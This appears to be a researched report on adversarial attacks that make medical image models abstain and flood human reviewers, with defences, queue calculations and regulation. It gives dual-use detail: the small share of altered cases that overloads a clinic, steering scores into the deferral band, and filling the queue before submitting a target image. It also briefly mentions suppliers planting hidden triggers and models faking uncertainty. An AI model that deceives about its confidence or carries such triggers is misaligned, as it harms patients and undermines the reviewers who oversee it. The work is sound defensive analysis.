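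The proofs take much longer for image models than for small ones. On a laptop, proofs for the loan model took 0.42 seconds per reference case, so an audit of 1,000 cases would take seven minutes. For the age model, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph, so 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

The check has two larger weaknesses. First, it can find false uncertainty only among people represented in the reference cases, and in the experiments detection became less reliable as the researchers removed more of the targeted group from those cases. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a group is being targeted may not collect enough of its cases. Second, poor calibration also has innocent causes, so a failed check is a reason to investigate, not proof of dishonesty. Even an innocent failure would be worth finding for a hospital, because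 it means people are reviewing cases the model could have decided.

### Defences that give abstaining a cost

Chen and colleagues propose stratified rejection, in which the penalty for rejecting an image depends on how much someone has altered it. Rejecting an unaltered image carries the same penalty as a wrong answer, and the penalty stays the same or falls as the alteration grows. They reason that a model should be able to classify a slightly altered image, but may have no better option than rejection when the alteration is large.

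Their own defence, CPR, searches around each new image for a tiny change that would alter the model's answer, and rejects the image if it finds one. The table gives the share of images on which an attacker could cause either an accepted wrong answer or a rejection that counts as an error. In the "charged" columns, a rejection counts as an error if the alteration is no more than a tenth of the attacker's limit. The attackers know the model and the defence in full.

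| Method | Digits, rejection free | Digits, rejection charged | Everyday photographs, rejection free | Everyday photographs, rejection charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 16.8% | 100% | 72.3% | 100% |
| Robust model with a confidence threshold | 6.0% | 6.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The same robust model with CPR | 4.2% | 4.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

Penalizing a model for rejecting slightly altered images eliminates CCAT's apparent robustness and hardly affects the other two. This is good evidence that a model can resist attack without rejecting everything that looks slightly odd. But an attacker could still succeed against CPR on about 43% of the everyday photographs, and on 78% when allowed alterations twice as large. The tests used standard sets of digits and photographs, with no medical images.

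The defence also creates work when nobody is attacking. Chen and colleagues set CPR to reject about 5% of the photographs that the model would have classified correctly. At that rate, for the invented model that is right on 920 of 1,000 scans, people would review about 46 scans that it had read correctly.

#### Catching manipulation without abstaining too often

A simplified version of Chen and colleagues' theory shows why the two goals conflict. A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each label. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 10 units and the system rejects every image within 2 units of a boundary between regions.

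- To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to move the image across the boundary and 2 units beyond it. Only images less than 8 units from the boundary are at risk, compared with 10 if the system never rejects.
- To force a rejection, the attacker only has to bring the image within 2 units of the boundary. Images up to 12 units away are at risk.

Widening the rejection zone protects some images from errors that the model would otherwise accept, but exposes others to attacks that force it to abstain. Chen and colleagues proved that for some kinds of data, no rule can avoid this trade-off.

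Chen and colleagues' sliding penalty favours rejecting heavily altered inputs, because rejecting them carries little or no penalty. This makes sense for safety, but it doesn't describe a reviewer's workload. A radiologist who receives a heavily altered scan still has to open it, and a forced deferral takes up a place in the queue whatever the size of the alteration. A penalty that represents an attacker who wants to create work would have to be the same for every size. CPR is weakest under penalties of that kind. On the digits, with a penalty that fell gradually instead of stopping early, CPR's average loss was 0.130, compared with 0.075 for the same robust model with a plain confidence threshold.

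In *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2025) study an earlier step, choosing a surrogate loss to train a classifier that may abstain when someone has altered its inputs. This is the consistency problem from learning-to-defer theory, with an attacker added.

#### Evidential adversarial training

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that several leading methods of adversarial training make abstention work worse. The models answered more altered images correctly, but their uncertainty became less useful for identifying wrong answers. This is compatible with Ledda and colleagues' result, because an attacker may be less able to change each score even if the scores rank the cases badly. A hospital that bought a "robust" model for its accuracy under attack could still end up with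 a worse deferral system.

Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training, or EV-AT. The network gives each label an amount of evidence. To get a label's probability, it adds one to that label's evidence and divides by the total for all labels, with one added for each. With two labels, evidence of 8 and 0 gives the first label a probability of 9/10, or 90%. Evidence of 89 and 9 also gives 90%, but the total is ten times as large. During training, the method searches for altered images that change the evidence most, and penalizes the difference from the evidence for the original image.

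If the evidence stays stable, so does the confidence. Sournac and colleagues proved that if an alteration changes every label's total by no more than about 5%, it changes each probability by no more than about 10%. A confidence of 90% could then fall no lower than about 81%, so the case would still pass a threshold of 80%. Training can make it more likely that the totals change this little, but it doesn't guarantee this for a new image.

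Their stated aim is for the model to decide at least some minimum share of altered inputs and make as few errors as possible on those it decides. This minimum is closer to what a clinic would need than a penalty for abstaining that shrinks as the alteration grows. If a model had to decide at least 80% of altered cases, an attacker could make it defer at most 20% of them to people. However, the training pursues this aim only indirectly, through the penalty on unstable evidence, so the finished model may not meet the minimum.

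On CIFAR-10, EV-AT combined accuracy and useful uncertainty better than the earlier methods, averaged over ordinary and altered images. Sournac and colleagues describe an ideal model that stays confident when an alteration leaves its answer correct and becomes unsure when the alteration makes it wrong. An attacker could cause few needless reviews with such a model. But it would still send people every altered case that it would otherwise get wrong, so an attacker who can often make its answers wrong could still create many reviews.

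## Whether such an attack could overload a real clinic

An attacker would need a reason to overload a clinic and a way to get enough altered cases into its list. About two such cases an hour would overload the clinic in the queue example.

### How few cases it takes

In that example, 100 cases arrive each hour, the model defers 10% of them and the reviewers can finish 12. Suppose an attacker replaces a share s of the cases with inputs on which the model always abstains. The hourly number of deferrals is then

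10 × (1 − s) + 100 × s = 10 + 90s.

This reaches 12 when s is 2/90 (about 2.2%), or about 18 cases in an eight-hour day. A smaller attack still causes delay. At 1%, the average time to a decision rises from 30 minutes to 55, and at 2% it would eventually reach five hours.

A larger attack can quickly create a backlog that takes hours to clear. If the attacker replaces 10% of the cases, reviewers receive 19 deferrals an hour and the backlog grows by seven an hour. After four hours, 28 extra cases are waiting. Reviewers can normally finish only two more cases an hour than they receive, so they would need another 14 hours to catch up.

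Spare capacity raises the share an attacker needs, but reviewers then have less to do on ordinary days.

| Reviews the staff can finish per hour | Time reviewers are busy without an attack | Share of cases the attacker must replace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 67% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 50% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 100% |

The last row is the fallback that Lorenz and colleagues recommend, with enough staff for the whole load.

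Clinics that automate the most are the easiest to overload. If every clinic has 20% more review capacity than it normally needs, a clinic that defers 30% of its cases reaches its limit when an attacker replaces 8.6% of all its cases. A clinic that defers 5% reaches its limit at 1.1%.

These figures hold only if every altered input forces a deferral and takes as long to review as a real case. In the backdoor experiments, the most robust digit model abstained on about 66% of marked images. At that rate, the attacker would need to replace 3.6% of cases instead of 2.2%. Review time matters more, because the attacker would need to replace 20% of cases if reviewers could recognise and dismiss a fake in a fifth of the usual time. Subtle changes to real patients' scans are therefore much more effective than obvious fakes, because a reviewer has to read each scan in full and the patient still needs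 a result.

### Who could supply the cases

| Source | What an attacker could do | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who upload photographs | Open many accounts and submit any file | Identity checks, fees, automatic requests for a better photograph |
| A referring clinic | Send poor or altered images of its own patients | A contract, named staff, a limited number of patients |
| A compromised scanner or image archive | Alter every image that passes through | Network security, checks against a record made at capture |
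| The model's supplier | Plant a hidden trigger or change the threshold | Tests on local cases before each update |

A scanner run by hospital staff is hard to flood from outside. Each image needs a patient in the room and a technician to position them, so an attacker can't simply add cases. They would have to tamper with the equipment or alter the files afterwards.

An open upload service has neither protection. The attacker controls the file completely and can submit as many as the service accepts. If an account costs $5 and allows one case, 18 cases a day would cost $90. The attacker may not need the laboratory methods, since a blurred photograph can also make a model abstain. The eye-screening software abstained on a fifth or more of ordinary photographs. A service can block blurred photographs by automatically asking for a new one instead of sending the bad one to a reviewer. The attacker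 then needs an image that is sharp enough to pass the quality check but still leaves the diagnosis uncertain.

There is good evidence that small changes can disrupt medical image models. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) attacked models that detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. On unaltered images, the models were right 91%, 95% and 88% of the time. With full access to each model, they reduced its accuracy to zero using changes too small to see. They then assumed the attacker had no copy of the model and developed the changes on a separate model of the same design. Accuracy still fell to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%. They argue that this second attack is realistic because most medical image models start from one of a few public networks.

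These attacks, however, were designed to produce wrong answers, and the models gave those answers with an average confidence above 90%. Many of the altered images would therefore have passed a confidence threshold and caused no deferral. An attacker who can see a two-label model's score could probably adapt the method to cause deferrals. As the change to the image grows, the score moves from confidently right to confidently wrong through the deferral band, so the attacker could stop when the score is inside the band. Without access to the score, an attacker would find a narrow band much harder to hit.

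Forced deferrals also send evidence of the attack to a human reviewer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a dishonest eye doctor could stick a printed pattern on a camera lens, altering every photograph without anyone touching the files. If the pattern caused deferrals, the first reviewer would probably see it. Even if the changes were invisible, a list full of easy cases that the model should have decided would be a sign of the attack.

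Someone who has broken into a hospital's image archive has simpler ways to stop the hospital's work than altering scans until a model abstains. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients elsewhere. Altering scans would make sense mainly for an intruder who wanted the disruption to look like a fault. Likewise, a supplier could increase deferrals by changing the threshold in an update, though a hidden trigger would be harder to trace.

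### Motives

Finlayson and colleagues focus on financial motives. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. One of their examples is a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If insurers required software to confirm each diagnosis before they paid, a doctor like this would have a reason to alter images. Borderline cases would be the safest to alter, because even an expert could not show that the software's answer was wrong. An insurer could have the opposite motive, since making mild disease look like none would let it avoid paying for surgery.

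In all of these examples, the attacker wants a particular diagnosis and wants nobody to notice. Overloading reviewers serves that purpose badly, because staff notice a growing list. It would make more sense in a few other situations:

- A company that earns a fee for each human read gains when the model defers more, as long as its own staff can keep up.
- Someone with a fraudulent claim might want reviewers to be too busy to look at it closely.
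- An organisation that profits from slow decisions could make its own model defer, like the lender in the *Confidential Guardian* example.
- A saboteur or extortionist might want the disruption itself.

Patients could cause the same problem without meaning any harm. In the British survey mentioned earlier, only 5% of respondents supported autonomous AI in radiology. If 2% or 3% of an upload service's patients learned that a blurred photograph would get them a doctor, the reviewers' list would grow as fast as under an attack. A service could avoid this by letting patients ask for a doctor openly and staffing for those requests.

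### The record so far

Finlayson and colleagues' medical scenarios are hypothetical. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* in its catalogue of attack techniques. The entry describes adversaries who flood an AI system with data that produces more detections, so that analysts waste time correcting them. It also covers floods of minor AI agent actions that need human approval. It does not report an incident in a clinic.

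Network security has faced a closely similar attack for more than 20 years. Intrusion-detection systems watch network traffic for known attack patterns and send alerts to a human operator. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) reports that in March 2001 the FBI warned about a program called Stick that could flood these systems with false alerts. Stick and a similar tool, Snot, read the patterns from Snort, a freely available detection system, and generated traffic to match them. The flood could fill the system's storage, exceed the rate at which it could send alerts, or leave the operator unable to find the real attacks. An intruder could therefore use the flood to hide a real attack.

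Snort's developers responded by ignoring certain packets that did not belong to an established connection. An attacker then had to send at least three packets for each such alert and find a computer on the network that would reply. This made flooding harder but did not stop it. Identity checks on an upload service would have a similar effect.

Tedesco and Aickelin added a limit on each type of alert. Their method, a token bucket, gives each type two tokens a second and stores up to 20. An alert uses one token, and if none is left, the system counts the alert but does not pass it on. On a recorded flood from a hacking contest, this reduced 300,741 alerts to 696. The recording contained no multi-step attack, so the test did not show whether the method preserves the alerts an operator needs. Tedesco and Aickelin acknowledge that simple throttling can drop important alerts and help an attacker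 hide.

A clinic can adopt the limit, but it can't discard the excess, because each deferred scan may belong to a different patient who needs a separate decision. Thousands of alerts from one flood may all mean the same thing, so a network operator can read one and ignore how many there are. Tedesco and Aickelin point out that network operators can buy more hardware more easily than they can find more trained people, and hospitals have the same difficulty.

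### Surges with innocent causes

An ordinary fault can overload reviewers just as easily. Suppose the clinic's 100 hourly cases come equally from five scanners. If the clinic replaces one scanner and the model's deferral rate on that machine's images rises from 10% to 20%, reviewers receive 12 deferrals an hour, 8 from the old machines and 4 from the new one. This is the same total as in the 2.2% attack. A software update that shifts the scores slightly could have a larger effect if many cases are close to the threshold, as they were in some of the tests on stored records.

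The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends monitoring for causes of changed performance, including new patient populations, shifts in disease prevalence or input data, changes in how people use the device, and corrupted data such as missing values and duplicate records. Duplicates alone could fill the example clinic's capacity. If a fault sent a fifth of the scans twice, the model would receive 120 cases each hour and defer 12.

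Field data suggest that clinics should expect more abstentions than they planned for. The eye-screening system IDx-DR abstained more than six times as often in later use as in its approval study, and a rise of just 20% is enough to fill the example clinic's capacity.

To tell a fault from an attack, a clinic has to look at where the waiting cases come from, not just how many there are. A rise that began on the day of an update and affects every site suggests a fault, while a rise confined to new accounts is more suspicious. The immediate response is the same either way, because real patients are waiting. So even a clinic that thinks an attack is unlikely can justify most of the following defences by the risk of ordinary faults.

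### Operational defences

An alarm on the deferral rate is cheap but works much better against large surges than small ones. Suppose exactly 100 cases arrive each hour and the alarm sounds at 20 deferrals. In a clinic open eight hours a day, chance alone would trigger it about once every two months. If an attacker replaced 10% of the cases, the alarm would have about a 40% chance of sounding each hour, so staff would probably know within two or three hours. If the attacker replaced only 2.2%, the chance would be about 1% an hour. Counting deferrals over a full day helps detect the smaller attack. An alarm set at 97 deferrals a day, compared with the usual 80, would catch it on about half of days and give a false alarm on about one day in 40.

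Per-source limits contain an attack from one place. Suppose ten referring clinics each send 10 cases an hour and the model defers one from each on average. If each clinic can place only two deferred cases an hour on the main list, a clinic that floods the system raises the hourly total from 10 to 11, which the reviewers can handle. Cases above the limit go on a separate list. An honest clinic would exceed two deferrals in about 7% of hours by chance, but a token bucket would let it save unused places for those hours. Honest clinics that have more deferrals because of old cameras or many elderly patients would still wait longest. On an upload service, limits do little unless each account belongs to a verified person.

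Reading urgent cases first protects the patients who would suffer most from a delay. If two of the deferred cases each hour are urgent, the queue model predicts that they will get a decision in about 11 minutes on average, however many other cases are waiting. Staff should judge urgency from the referral, not the AI's score, because an attacker may control the score. Routine cases could still wait indefinitely during a long attack, and the attacker could label fake cases as urgent.

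Reserve staff can raise capacity from 12 to 20 reviews an hour. If they arrived two hours into the 10% attack, 14 extra cases would already be waiting. The larger team would finish 20 cases an hour and receive 19, so clearing the backlog would take another 14 hours unless someone stopped the attack. The reserve mainly gives the clinic time to investigate. The clinic would have to pay these clinicians to be on call or take them away from other work.

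The clinic also needs a fixed rule for what to do when the list of cases awaiting review is full. It might stop accepting routine cases, send them to another hospital or go back to its old appointment system. Each option delays care for someone, and diverting patients can also be dangerous. Managers should choose before a crisis, because during one they will be more tempted by the quickest solution of letting the model decide more cases.

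Checks on the images can help identify the cause. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash, a short code calculated from the file, as soon as they take an image. The hospital can recalculate it when the image reaches the model to see whether anyone has changed the file. This would reveal tampering in the archive, but it would not reveal a pattern on the camera lens or help with a photograph from a patient's own phone. The researchers also expect a system-wide standard to be very hard to introduce, since hospitals are slow to update their software. As recently as 2013, most American hospitals used a disease-coding system published in 1978.

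### How a lower threshold turns overload into missed disease

Some of the queueing rules described earlier lower the confidence threshold as the backlog grows, so that the model decides more cases itself. This works when the extra cases are genuine, but during an attack it removes genuine cases from the reviewers' queue instead of the attacker's.

If the attacker replaces 10% of the cases, the reviewers receive 10 fakes and 9 genuine deferrals an hour but can review only 12 cases. The attacker can make the model as uncertain as possible about the fakes, so they stay on the list when the threshold falls. To bring the total down to 12, the system has to decide seven of the nine genuine cases itself. If the model is wrong on 15% of these and a reviewer would be wrong on 4%, deciding them automatically adds 0.77 errors an hour, or about six in an eight-hour day. With 12 fakes an hour, no genuine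 case would reach a reviewer.

A gate-keeper can only clear cases as normal, so each of its errors on those cases is a missed disease. As with a shortage of reviewers, the short waiting list would hide the problem. An attacker could also exploit the change by filling the list first and then submitting the image they want the model to accept, as intruders do with alert floods.

The cap on the chance of error, proposed earlier for moving thresholds, limits this damage. The clinic could also calculate the threshold from the usual number of deferrals and ignore cases above a source's limit. Both measures make patients wait longer during a genuine rush, so an emergency department would also need reserve staff.

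### What regulators ask for

#### United States

The FDA finalized the current version of its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the revision added no new technical requirements. The guidance covers AI devices and lists availability as one of five security objectives. The FDA also names delayed diagnosis as one way cyberattacks harm patients.

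A model that abstains on every case is still running, so a manufacturer could argue that it remains available. But the delay to patients would still be the kind of harm the guidance describes. *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, covers the earlier 2025 version, which came closer to the problem of overloaded staff. That version used the example of bedside monitors that all restart at once when there are too few staff to watch the patients.

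Unlike the guidance, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding. It has applied since March 2023 to new submissions for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Manufacturers must show the FDA how they meet the law's security requirements.

The FDA's AI guidance from January 2025 was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe any quality checks on incoming data and how these fit the device's intended use. This is relevant to eye-screening software, where a strict quality check created much of the extra work. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the common 510(k) route, which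 relies on similarity to an existing device, but it may require one for new types of device and for those that need full approval.

*FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, lists the AI threats that the draft identifies. They include poisoned training data, stolen models and inputs crafted to deceive a model, but not overloaded reviewers. The FDA may ask about more than the draft covers. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase in security questions about AI devices, even for products that never connect to the internet.

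#### European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, notice when it behaves abnormally, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires the system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with measures where appropriate against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It is unclear whether a needless abstention counts as a mistake. Article 14 fits the overload problem better, since a reviewer with hundreds of waiting cases can hardly oversee the system effectively, but the article sets no minimum number of staff.

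These requirements do not yet apply to AI in regulated products. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release, announced that Parliament had approved a law amending the Act, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval later that month. Under the amended timetable, the rules for high-risk AI in products covered by the Act's Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Annex I included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act.

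Manufacturers also lack most of the technical standards that would set out how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Both sets of rules deal mainly with the manufacturer, who can add an input check or an alarm but can't decide how many radiologists a hospital employs. The FDA describes cybersecurity as a responsibility that manufacturers share with health-care facilities. For deferral systems, the manufacturer could state how far the deferral rate might rise under faults and attacks, and the hospital could use that figure to plan its review capacity and decide what to do when the review list is full.
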